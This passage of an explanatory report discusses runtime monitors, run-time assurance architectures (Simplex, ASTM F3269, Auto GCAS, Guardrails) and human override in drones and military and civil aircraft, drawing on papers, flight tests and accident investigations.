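A monitor is software too, and the tool that generates its code can contain mistakes. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built CopilotVerifier, which produces a proof for each C program that Copilot generates. The argument resembles mathematical induction:

1. When the monitor starts, the values stored in the C program match those in the written rule.
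2. If they match at any moment and both receive the same input, they still match one step later, and both raise the same alarms.

Together these statements cover a flight of any length. CopilotVerifier breaks them into small logical claims and passes them to an automatic solver. For a simple thermostat, it produces 5 claims for the start and 44 for the step.

The work exposed bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, a function in the generated code returned 1 for an input of zero when it should have returned 0. A tester would find that only by trying exactly zero. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors with these proofs on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

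The proof assumes that the C compiler works correctly and that the code responding to an alarm does not overwrite the monitor's memory. CopilotVerifier also addresses only whether the code matches the rule, which Scott and colleagues distinguish from whether the rule is the right one.

*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2017) includes a fuel rule for ARTIS that calculates the fraction of fuel *used* but issues its most urgent refuelling warning when that fraction is below 10%. An aircraft with full tanks would therefore trigger the warning. The error may exist only in the printed version, but if code implemented the rule as printed, a proof that the code matched the rule would succeed even though the monitor was wrong.

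### Recognizing unfamiliar images

Designers use neural networks to identify runways in images because nobody can write a simple rule that separates runway pixels from other pixels. Such a network can fail, as TaxiNet did, when its images differ from its training data, and its output gives no sign of the failure. Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, but it must not flag every new runway.

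Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well this works for a network that locates runways during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen before. By their strict standard, it made an error in 20.2% of the images. They tried three monitors:

- A flight-conditions monitor rejects images taken outside the range of positions and attitudes for which the engineers designed the network.
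- An appearance monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values compared with the training set.
- An internal monitor compares values inside the network with those that accompanied correct answers during training.

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
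|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the number of missed errors, but the network is still wrong in about 18% of the images that get through. Discarding images at random would give an error rate of about 20%, and the appearance monitor is only slightly better than that.

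The appearance monitor was much better at catching errors when the researchers deliberately degraded the images. In the thickest fog, it caught almost every error by rejecting about 95% of the images. With light random noise, it rejected nearly all the images, including the two-thirds that the network had read correctly. But with a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those failures.

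Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. They used a small network and simple monitors to illustrate a method, so better designs should improve on their results. During a real approach, software could also combine many images, although fog or a dirty lens would affect them all.

### When the sensors are too poor for the decision

A reading can pass every test and still be too imprecise for the decision the aircraft has to make. Costello and Xu used the simulated surveillance aircraft described earlier to look for the point where this happens. The intruder flew straight at it from 60 nautical miles away at 300 knots.

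The naval officers had accepted a track error, the distance between the combined track and the intruder's true position, of up to 800 metres for the decision to withdraw at 20 nautical miles and 400 metres for the decision to flee at 10. To use these limits, designers need to know how much sensor error they allow. Costello and Xu fitted a formula to their 729 runs and lowered the limits to 727 and 363 metres, to leave room for the formula's own mistakes. If both sensors have the same typical angular error a, in degrees, and a typical range error of 3 nautical miles, the formula reduces to:

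track error at 20 nautical miles ≈ 228a − 545 metres

track error at 10 nautical miles ≈ 197a − 502 metres

The aircraft can therefore judge soundly when to withdraw if its sensors' angular error is at most about 5.6 degrees, and when to flee if the error is at most about 4.4 degrees. If the sensors degraded to an error of 5 degrees, the aircraft could still judge when to withdraw but not when to flee.

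The formula held up fairly well in 25 new runs, with average errors of 6% at 20 nautical miles and 9% at 10. It once overestimated the track error by 30%, which is the safe direction, and never underestimated it by more than 9%. However, every run used the same sequence of random draws and changed only their scale, so a different sequence might move the thresholds. The formula also implies that a worse radar range measurement slightly improves the track, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

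In flight, the software could estimate *a* from the recent spread of its residuals and stop relying on the track once *a* passed the limit. A constant error, such as one caused by a bent sensor mount, would not widen the spread, so detecting it would need a separate check.

### What monitors miss

A monitor cannot detect an error that it shares with the system it checks. For example, a rule against stopping the MK30's motors above 2 metres would have allowed the shutdown if it had used the same false altitude as the landing software. Volocopter's engineers avoided this problem in their check on nearby traffic. An attacker can fake the positions that other aircraft broadcast, so the monitor compares them with direct measurements from a second sensor.

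Sometimes an aircraft has independent data but its designers never required it to compare them, as with the laser and satellite heights on Watchkeeper WK006's last approach. The two heights differed by about 110 metres, so the residual test would have given a score of about 120 even with a generous expected spread of 10 metres. Adolf and colleagues observe that systems often fail because of incomplete requirements rather than coding errors. A monitor whose rules come from the same requirements will have the same gaps.

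An alarm can also be correct but too late to help. The ICAROUS rule becomes false only when an intruder is already within 250 feet (76 metres). If the two aircraft are closing head-on at 100 metres per second, that leaves about three-quarters of a second before collision. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared would move less than a metre in that time.

Monitors can gain time by predicting. If s is the intruder's position relative to the drone and v is its relative velocity, the time until the two are closest is:

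t = −(s · v)/(v · v)

A rule that warns at t = 30 seconds would trigger when the same intruder was still 3 kilometres away. Scott and colleagues verified a monitor that uses this formula, and Volocopter's geofence monitor similarly estimates the time until a breach. However, the formula adds the assumption that both aircraft will fly straight on. If the intruder turns, the alarm may be needless or come late.

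### The cost of false alarms

Lowering a threshold catches smaller errors but produces more false alarms. For the altimeter in the example, a threshold of 25 misses sudden jumps smaller than about 11 metres, and lowering it to 9 reduces that limit to about 7 metres. But at ten readings a second, a threshold of 9 would produce a false alarm by chance every 37 seconds, compared with one every two days at 25.

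Even one false alarm every two days of flight can be too many. If the altimeter fails once in 1,000 flight hours, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. Requiring three consecutive scores above 9 before raising an alarm reduces false alarms to roughly one in 1,400 hours and delays a true alarm by only a fifth of a second. This false-alarm rate assumes independent errors, but a gust that disturbs one reading will probably disturb the next two.

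People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong, as Watchkeeper's crews did with fault codes 644 and 649. Software, by contrast, carries out its programmed response every time. If that response is to abandon the landing, each false alarm uses fuel and commits the aircraft to another approach.

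## Run-time assurance: automatic limits and backup controllers

An alarm protects an aircraft only if something acts on it. *Run-time assurance* (RTA) makes the response automatic. When a trusted monitor detects that a less trusted controller is about to take the aircraft past a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers can then fly software they cannot verify, such as a neural network, as long as they can verify the parts around it.

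### Simplex: a simple controller guards a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a much faster one. The system runs the fast program, which is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, change or delete any. The system then checks that the items are in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

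Flying has no such check, because nobody can prove that a command to bank 20 degrees is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check the result of the command instead. If the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft afterwards, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. This design is known as Simplex, and it works in a loop:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A trusted monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
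3. If that state is in the *safe set*, the states from which the backup controller can still keep the aircraft within its limits, a switch passes the command on.
4. If it is not, the switch connects the backup controller.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was designed, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 747's control laws count as simple because engineers understand them well. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could stabilise it.

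Simplex differs from ordinary redundancy. According to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of a 2001 paper by Sha, reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on how different the versions are. Two complex controllers from separate teams may both fail in a situation that neither team foresaw.

Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, the backup runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault in an agreed list. The fault list matters most for situational awareness, because if it omits false sensor data, a backup can be proven correct and still fly the aircraft into the ground.

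### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards body ASTM International published an industry standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It calls the untrusted controller a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function", and a human may fill either role.

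The standard adds a component that Sha's diagram lacks, an *input manager* that checks data before the monitor and the backup use them. The input manager must reject or mark impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and test whether independent measurements are consistent under a known model of how the aircraft behaves. The residual tests described earlier are one way to check this consistency.

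ASTM also separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the backup takes over. The gap between them has to cover every delay. An aircraft sinking at 200 feet per second, with half a second to detect the problem and another half to switch controllers, loses 200 feet before the backup takes over, and then needs more height to level off.

Designers must also calculate the system's *coverage*. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the sets of states that each backup can handle, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, then:

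coverage = (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The aircraft is protected only where at least one backup and one monitor both work. Suppose a drone's backup can fly it at any height, but its monitor relies on a terrain map too coarse to use below 100 feet. The drone is then unprotected whenever it lands. The designer must add another monitor or keep the complex function from flying the drone below 100 feet.

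The backup's output must also be available at the moment of selection, which was not true of the standby computer on Watchkeeper WK043. The standard also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms and protection against rapid switching between controllers. One way to prevent such switching is to let the backup take over at 18,900 feet but return control only at 19,100.

Several monitors can also issue incompatible commands at once, so the standard requires an arbitrator to choose between them. NASA has flown one on a research drone. Skoog's slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, describe flights in which a planned route, a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle led to conflicting commands. The software ranked the threats by consequence, putting a collision with another aircraft (loss of life) above hitting the ground (loss of property). That order suits a drone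 with no one aboard over a desert, but it may not suit one over a town, where a crash could also kill people.

### How regulators treat it

The complex software cannot be proven safe to the required level, so the monitor and backup must be. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the standard's working group, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues say that these parts need the same level of assurance as the function they guard. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, they must meet level A, the strictest in aviation. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe a typical split in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function only level C.

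Fenn and colleagues add that a monitor that only disconnects a faulty function is suitable when losing the function is less harmful than getting a wrong output from it. A taxiing aircraft can stop if the monitor disconnects its steering software, but a jet in flight needs something else to fly it.

Following the standard does not by itself bring approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, which it still lists as active in 2026, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. The standard gives developers a way to argue for approval, and they have to agree with the certification authority on what the protected system includes. An FAA software specialist co-wrote Nagarajan's paper, so regulators have helped to shape the method. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using RTA to enforce limits such as those on height and area in Europe, where some drone rules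 depend on the risk of the particular mission.

Developers hope run-time assurance will make updates easier. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the goal as getting the FAA to agree that a drone's complex function can change without recertifying the whole aircraft. That is reasonable if the monitor and backup are separate from what changes. A monitor that used the MK30's altitude readings, for example, would have needed checking again after the update that led to the crashes.

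Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitor and backup simpler than the learned software. They clearly can for a height limit, but a monitor that has to recognise every unsafe landing site might need its own neural network.

### Three ways to intervene

The F-16 fighter family provides three working examples of run-time assurance. All three guard a human pilot or experimental software, but they differ in how much control they take away and what information they require.

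| | X-62A safety trips | Auto GCAS | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The aircraft nears one of over 200 limits | The predicted escape path comes too close to the ground | The predicted backup turn comes close to a limit |
| Response | Disconnects the experimental controller and stabilises the aircraft | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g | Mixes in a growing share of the backup's command |
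| Who flies next | The safety pilot | The original pilot | The original pilot, who usually keeps some control throughout |
| Main information needed | The aircraft's own state | State, position and a terrain map | State, position and the boundaries |

The X-62A's safety trips are the oldest of the three. The Air Current reports that engineers proved them in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when the aircraft received its machine-learning upgrade in 2022. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said that every test with learned software, including the dogfights, had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

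That assessment depends on the last step, in which a trained human takes over. Because the human is ready to do so, the trip system only has to stabilise the aircraft for a short time. An uncrewed jet with the same limits would need a backup controller that could fly it home and land it.

### Auto GCAS: a record of saves and a map

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. It is the standard's main worked example of RTA, with the pilot as the untrusted function. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn, after which the F-16 dived towards the ground. The system rolled the wings level and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery.

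The system continually predicts the path of its escape manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain. It waits until almost the last moment, because pilots would distrust a system that interrupted ordinary low flying. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second and needs 1.5 seconds to roll level. It loses 150 metres during the roll. A 5 g pull-up then follows an arc with radius:

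r ≈ v²/(4g) = 200²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres

The arc costs another r(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. The jet must therefore start its escape at least 287 metres above the ground. (This simple calculation leaves out any safety buffer.)

Sources usually credit the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December. But Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same total and still describes 2020 as the future, so the count may be years out of date. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

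Counting a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and some of these pilots might have recovered in time. The case of the unconscious student is stronger evidence. The system addresses the main cause of F-16 pilot deaths, since controlled flight into the ground accounts for 75% of them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The armed forces seem convinced. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

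This success came from replacing a pilot's faulty awareness with the machine's, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when the machine is wrong. If the jet in the example overestimates its height by 60 metres, it starts its escape at 227 metres instead of 287 and hits the ground. A horizontal error can have the same result in mountains. On a 30-degree slope, a 100-metre position error can make the estimated ground height about 58 metres too high or too low. A mast built since the last survey will be missing from the map.

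*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained in simulation to perform the escape. The network receives a grid of distances to the ground ahead, which the researchers call "pseudo-lidar". These distances come from the stored map, not a laser, so a hill missing from the map would also be missing from the grid. The design also reverses Simplex by making a learned controller the backup. The network may find better escape routes than a fixed pull-up, but engineers would have to prove that it is safe or guard it with another backup.

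### Guardrails: gradual intervention

Abrupt takeovers work poorly for aircraft that must operate near their limits for long periods. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mixes the pilot's commands with a backup controller's, increasing the backup's share as the aircraft approaches a limit.

The designers first write each limit as a margin that is positive on the safe side. For a floor at 18,700 feet, the margin is:

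m = altitude − 18,700

A ceiling and a geofence have margins of their own, and the system uses the smallest.

The current margin is not enough, though. A jet 500 feet above the floor is safe in level flight but may be doomed in a steep dive. Guardrails therefore forecasts what would happen if the backup took over immediately. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from the fence without changing height. At speed v and bank angle φ, its radius is:

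R = v²/(g tan φ)

At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius R is about 2.35 kilometres. A jet heading straight at the fence must start the turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

Let h be the smallest margin anywhere on the forecast path. The complete definition also requires the aircraft to finish the turn within the forecast time T:

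h(x) = min { m at every moment from now to T, completion of the turn at T }

Here "completion" is a number that is zero or more once the aircraft has turned far enough. The safe set consists of the states with h ≥ 0, from which the backup can still save the aircraft. Computing this set in advance for every possible state would be extremely demanding, but Guardrails only has to simulate one turn from the current state, repeatedly.

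It then blends the commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_d + λu_b, where λ = e^(−β max(0,h))

Here u_d is the command that the pilot wants, u_b is the backup's command, and λ is the backup's share. Designers choose β to set how close to the limit the intervention begins. With β = 0.01 per foot, the shares are:

| Forecast margin h | Backup's share λ |
|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.7% |
| 200 feet | 14% |
| 100 feet | 37% |
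| 50 feet | 61% |
| 0 feet | 100% |

Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down, asking for a load of 0.2 g, while the backup asks for 1.5 g to pull up. At a margin of 50 feet, the blended command is 0.39 × 0.2 + 0.61 × 1.5, or about 1 g, which is what level flight requires. The aircraft can therefore fly along just above the floor while the pilot keeps pushing. (The values of β and the two commands are illustrative.)

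The safety proof concerns the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. There λ is 1, so the backup alone flies the aircraft and the pilot's command has no effect. By definition, the backup can keep the aircraft within the limits from there, so the aircraft can reach the edge but cannot cross it, provided that the forecast is right.

Another approach looks for the smallest change that makes a command safe. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, choose the command closest to the desired one that still satisfies:

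rate of change of h ≥ −αh

In this method, h depends on the current state, not on a forecast. If h were height above the floor and α were 0.1 per second, the aircraft could sink at 50 feet per second when 500 feet above the floor, but only at 10 feet per second when 100 feet above it. The method leaves safe commands unchanged, whereas blending slightly alters every command near a limit. However, the basic version can command more than the aircraft can deliver. Guardrails avoids this problem by starting from a turn that the aircraft can fly, while Molnar and colleagues tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable. They tested those controllers only in simulation.

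### The tests of September 2024

The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI, and the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report that the system completed all 14 test points over five flights.

The limits became harder in stages. The permitted load was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. The pilot also tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both altitude limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

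In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll back towards the fence, but with λ close to 1 the aircraft barely responded. Later tests combined the fence, the floor and the load limits, and one included ten minutes of repeated attempts to break them. In another, the system banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which is just inside the load limit.

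The measured load briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, although Guardrails had kept its own command between 0.2 and 4 g, as designed. Singletary and colleagues trace the overshoots to its simplified actuator model, in which the aircraft approaches a commanded load smoothly and never goes past it. The real control system is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues could have lowered the commanded limit slightly or used a better model.

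The overshoots were harmless, but they are a small example of f̂ differing from f, because the aircraft exceeded a limit in flight that was guaranteed to hold in the model. The model also treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind and changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

Near the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing. Each time the margin shrank, λ rose and the jet climbed, which widened the margin and let the pilot's push take effect again. A stronger backup share would have reduced the bouncing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more authority. The system also intervened rather far above the floor.

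Singletary and colleagues defend the simple model by pointing to drones and walking robots that have stayed safe with even simpler ones. That argument is fair as long as the real machine follows its commands closely. The tests are good evidence that blending works on a full-size jet against a hostile pilot, but weaker evidence that it would work against a learned controller, which might switch its commands much faster than a human can and exploit delays that the pilot never found.

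### How much margin an error needs

The monitor has only the estimate x̂, so it calculates h(x̂) and not h(x). If the aircraft's computers know how wrong the estimate can be, designers can allow for it. Suppose that x̂ is always within a distance ε of the true state x, and that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Then the true margin can be smaller than the calculated one by at most Lε:

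h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε

To guarantee h(x) ≥ 0, the monitor must therefore require:

h(x̂) ≥ Lε

Altitude is the easiest case. An error of one foot changes the margin above a floor by one foot, so L = 1. If the altitude can be wrong by 200 feet, the monitor has to enforce the 18,700-foot floor at an indicated 18,900 feet and the 22,700-foot ceiling at an indicated 22,500 feet. The pilot loses 400 of the 4,000 feet between the floor and ceiling, and an error of 2,000 feet would leave no usable airspace.

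L can be much larger for other quantities, because the forecast magnifies errors in them. At 200 metres per second, a pitch error of 1 degree makes the forecast vertical speed wrong by about 3.5 metres per second. The 180-degree turn in the earlier example takes about 37 seconds. If nothing corrects the error, the aircraft could end the turn about 130 metres lower than forecast, so L is about 130 metres per degree.

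The formula also covers only errors in the state, so the modelled dynamics f̂ used in the forecast need their own margin. If the jet is flying 10% faster than the model assumes, its turn radius is 21% larger, and a turn started at the last moment takes it about 500 metres past the fence. If the monitor and the main autopilot both use the same wrong mass, the monitor may classify an impossible escape as safe.

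A safety margin cannot cover an error of unlimited size, and a frozen probe, a spoofed satellite position or a bad software update can make a reading wrong by almost any amount. When the first of the MK30 drones stopped its propellers in mid-air, it was 66 metres up. If a monitor allowed the motors to stop only below 2 metres but had to tolerate an altitude error of 66 metres, it would have to wait for an indicated height of minus 64 metres, and the drone could never shut down after landing.

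A margin therefore helps with ordinary noise and drift, where engineers can measure ε. If the data is false, the system has to detect that its assumption about ε no longer holds and then act without relying on that data.

### Qantas flight 72: a protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The movement threw people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

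The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. Some spikes showed an angle of attack high enough for a stall, so the protective software lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, although the aircraft was flying normally.

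The computers had a filter for false readings. When a value suddenly departed from the others, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data. This worked for a single spike, but the software could accept a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended. The two other air data units were still sending correct values.

The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Ordinary testing could have done little to find a flaw in the filter that appeared so rarely. Airbus redesigned the software afterwards.

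Stall protection is a form of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. It normally makes an aircraft safer, and flight 72 doesn't justify removing it. But when a monitor can override the controller, bad data from the monitor's sensors can cause an accident. The same protection failed in the opposite way on XL Airways flight 888T, where frozen sensors kept it from acting during a real stall.

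### Giving the monitor better information

Independent sensors are the most direct remedy. Cofer describes a taxiing aircraft whose neural network finds the centre line in camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, one using satellite navigation, one detecting the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one adding up accelerations. The system can let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it. In an afternoon test, the researchers deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

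These monitors are not fully independent. The image-processing monitor can reset the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the image processor follows the wrong painted line, the error could spread to both. The system also relies on whichever monitor reports the highest confidence, so it can select a wrong estimate that has high confidence. Keeping one estimate separate would give a better check, although that estimate would drift more.

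### Limiting what a protection can do

Designers can also limit a protection's authority. A system that can lower the nose by only 2 degrees does less harm when its data is false than one that can lower it by 10. Designers can limit how long the protection acts, too, or require the trigger to persist before the protection responds in full.

Limiting a backup controller's authority makes it less effective in a real emergency. If the diving jet in the Auto GCAS example could pull only 2 g instead of 5, the radius of its arc would grow from 1,020 to about 4,080 metres. Including the roll, it would have to start its escape about 700 metres above the ground instead of 287. The system would then interrupt far more normal low flying, and pilots might switch it off. Auto GCAS has the greater authority and lets pilots override it. This is sensible for a crewed fighter, but an override doesn't help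 when nobody is watching the aircraft.

Blending also limits the backup's authority, by usually leaving the pilot a share of control. This protects against bad data less than it seems to, because a false altitude below the floor makes h negative and λ equal to 1, which gives the backup full control.

### Backups that need less information

A good backup should still work without the information that caused the trouble. Stopping on a taxiway requires only working brakes, not the aircraft's position. Guardrails' level turn requires altitude, attitude, speed and the position of the fence. Auto GCAS also needs a terrain map.

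Watchkeeper WK042 had no fallback for bad airspeed readings, but it could have used a less demanding backup. When airspeed readings fail, airline pilots set a nose angle and engine power known to give a safe speed. Software can do the same with gyroscopes and a throttle setting. This is better than relying on a false airspeed reading, although the resulting speed is only approximate because it depends on weight and ice.

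The backup has to match the fault. A level turn is a good response when an aircraft nears a geofence, but a bad one when its airspeed probe is blocked, because banking raises the stalling speed. At 45 degrees of bank the increase is 19%, which would take Watchkeeper's from 43 knots to about 51. A Watchkeeper flying at 50 knots with an indicated airspeed of 75 would stall in the turn.

Simple backup manoeuvres also work only for a limited time. Flying straight and level avoids a stall but does not avoid terrain, and it uses fuel. A multicopter can hover without a map, though it needs to sense its drift and has only minutes of battery left. Most of these manoeuvres keep the aircraft safe long enough for it to recover the lost information or for someone else to take control.

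## Human override: who can take control, and whether there is time

When a backup manoeuvre has bought some time, a human may take over. The attempt works only if that person notices the problem, understands it well enough to choose the right action, has a control that can carry it out, has a working link to the aircraft, and finishes in time. The probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(authority) × P(link) × P(in time)

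Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. If every one is 90%, the override succeeds only about 59% of the time.

Lieutenant Commander Adrian Hill of the Royal Navy met all five conditions aboard HMS Lancaster in the Gulf of Oman. UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy Peregrine drone saved from crashing* describes how a Peregrine, a 200-kilogram uncrewed helicopter, was hovering by itself about 60 feet off the ship's stern when a computer error sent it rapidly towards the sea. Hill saw it drop "almost out of the corner of my eye", pressed three buttons in the right order to take manual control, pulled up, and stopped the helicopter one or two feet above the water.

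Hill could see the aircraft directly and had controls that could fly it. Many operators have neither.

### Aboard, on the ground or watching a fleet

The human's position largely determines which conditions are hard to meet.

| | Safety pilot aboard | Remote pilot of one aircraft | Supervisor of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices trouble through | Eyes, ears, sense of motion and instruments | Data and video from the aircraft, unless it is in sight | Alerts and a map, with divided attention |
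| Can usually command | The flight controls | Anything from the flight controls to a short list of instructions | Instructions such as hold, return or land |
| Needs a radio link | No | Yes | Yes, to every aircraft |

A safety pilot has the best chance of taking control in time. On the autonomous UH-1, the pilot could see trees that the software was about to fly into and could take over without a radio signal. Even the X-62A's safety trips depend on a pilot who is ready to fly. But most autonomous aircraft have no cockpit for a safety pilot.

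### What a remote pilot can see and hear

Two landings without engine power show how useful a direct view is. On 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5 surveillance drone was circling near Lydd Airport in Kent when both its engines shut down. In *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) attributes the shutdown to a probable data error on the aircraft.

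A Tekever AR5 drone had one pilot in the ground control station and another outside. According to sUAS News' *AAIB investigation to Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021), the crew indoors noticed only that the drone did not seem to leave its circuit at the expected point. The pilot outside saw the nose drop more than normal and realised there was no engine noise. That pilot moved the throttles, got no response, then took control and landed the drone undamaged.

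In July 2022, a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper developed control problems in Romania, and the crew responsible for landing it wrongly concluded that its engine power was stuck. According to Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's combat aircraft, the pilot decided to land without power and cut off the fuel over the airfield. C4ISRNET's *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023) reports that faulty indications suggested the engine was still running. The crew tried to abandon the landing and go around, although they had already shut the engine down. The crash destroyed the $14.6 million aircraft.

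The Reaper's crew misdiagnosed the original fault, so "pilot error" is accurate but incomplete. Someone listening beside the runway would have had evidence about the engine independent of the aircraft's indicators, but a remote pilot's screen mostly displays the aircraft's own estimate, x̂. Video helps, though a forward-facing camera may not show whether an engine is running or how high the aircraft is above featureless ground.

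Designers can at least display the disagreements the software detects. On 11 December 2025, a navigation module fault took an experimental drone across its geofence over Salisbury Plain, and the crew lost control. They ended the flight after confirming that the drone was over a safe area. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026) reports that the operator then added a fallback to other navigation sources and a clear alert for anomalies in position data.

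### Controls that do less than expected, or more

Some crews can understand a fault and still be unable to correct it. Watchkeeper's crew, for example, cannot manually set a safe nose angle and engine power when the airspeed readings fail. A service inquiry passage quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Another Watchkeeper down* contrasts this with the older Hermes 450, which has a "sticks" mode for flying by hand.

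Gaps in training can also prevent a pilot from taking control. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, follows waypoints that planners enter weeks before a flight. If its pilot needs to use an airfield that is not in the plan, the pilot must land manually, but pilots "are not taught a manual landing", according to an accident report quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Emergency controls can also fail. In July 2019, the remote pilot of an Airspeeder prototype lost control during a demonstration at Goodwood in England and pressed a "kill switch" designed to end the flight immediately. The switch had no effect, and the aircraft climbed, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

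A working kill switch can also cause a crash if the pilot triggers it by accident. The AAIB's *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* (2021) describes a police-type quadcopter on an emergency-service flight that fell about 70 feet into a pond after its pilot, who had six hours of flying experience, accidentally operated the emergency cut-out. A fall from that height takes about two seconds, so there was almost no chance to undo the mistake.

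Changing modes can cause trouble even when the pilot does it deliberately. In June 2023, a Malloy T150 with eight motors crossed its geofence during a training flight in manual mode, and the software switched it to automatic. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual, and the aircraft was destroyed, according to the AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024). A throttle position that has no effect in automatic flight can become a command to descend as soon as manual control returns. Designers can prevent this by requiring the pilot to match the throttle to the current power before the switch takes effect.

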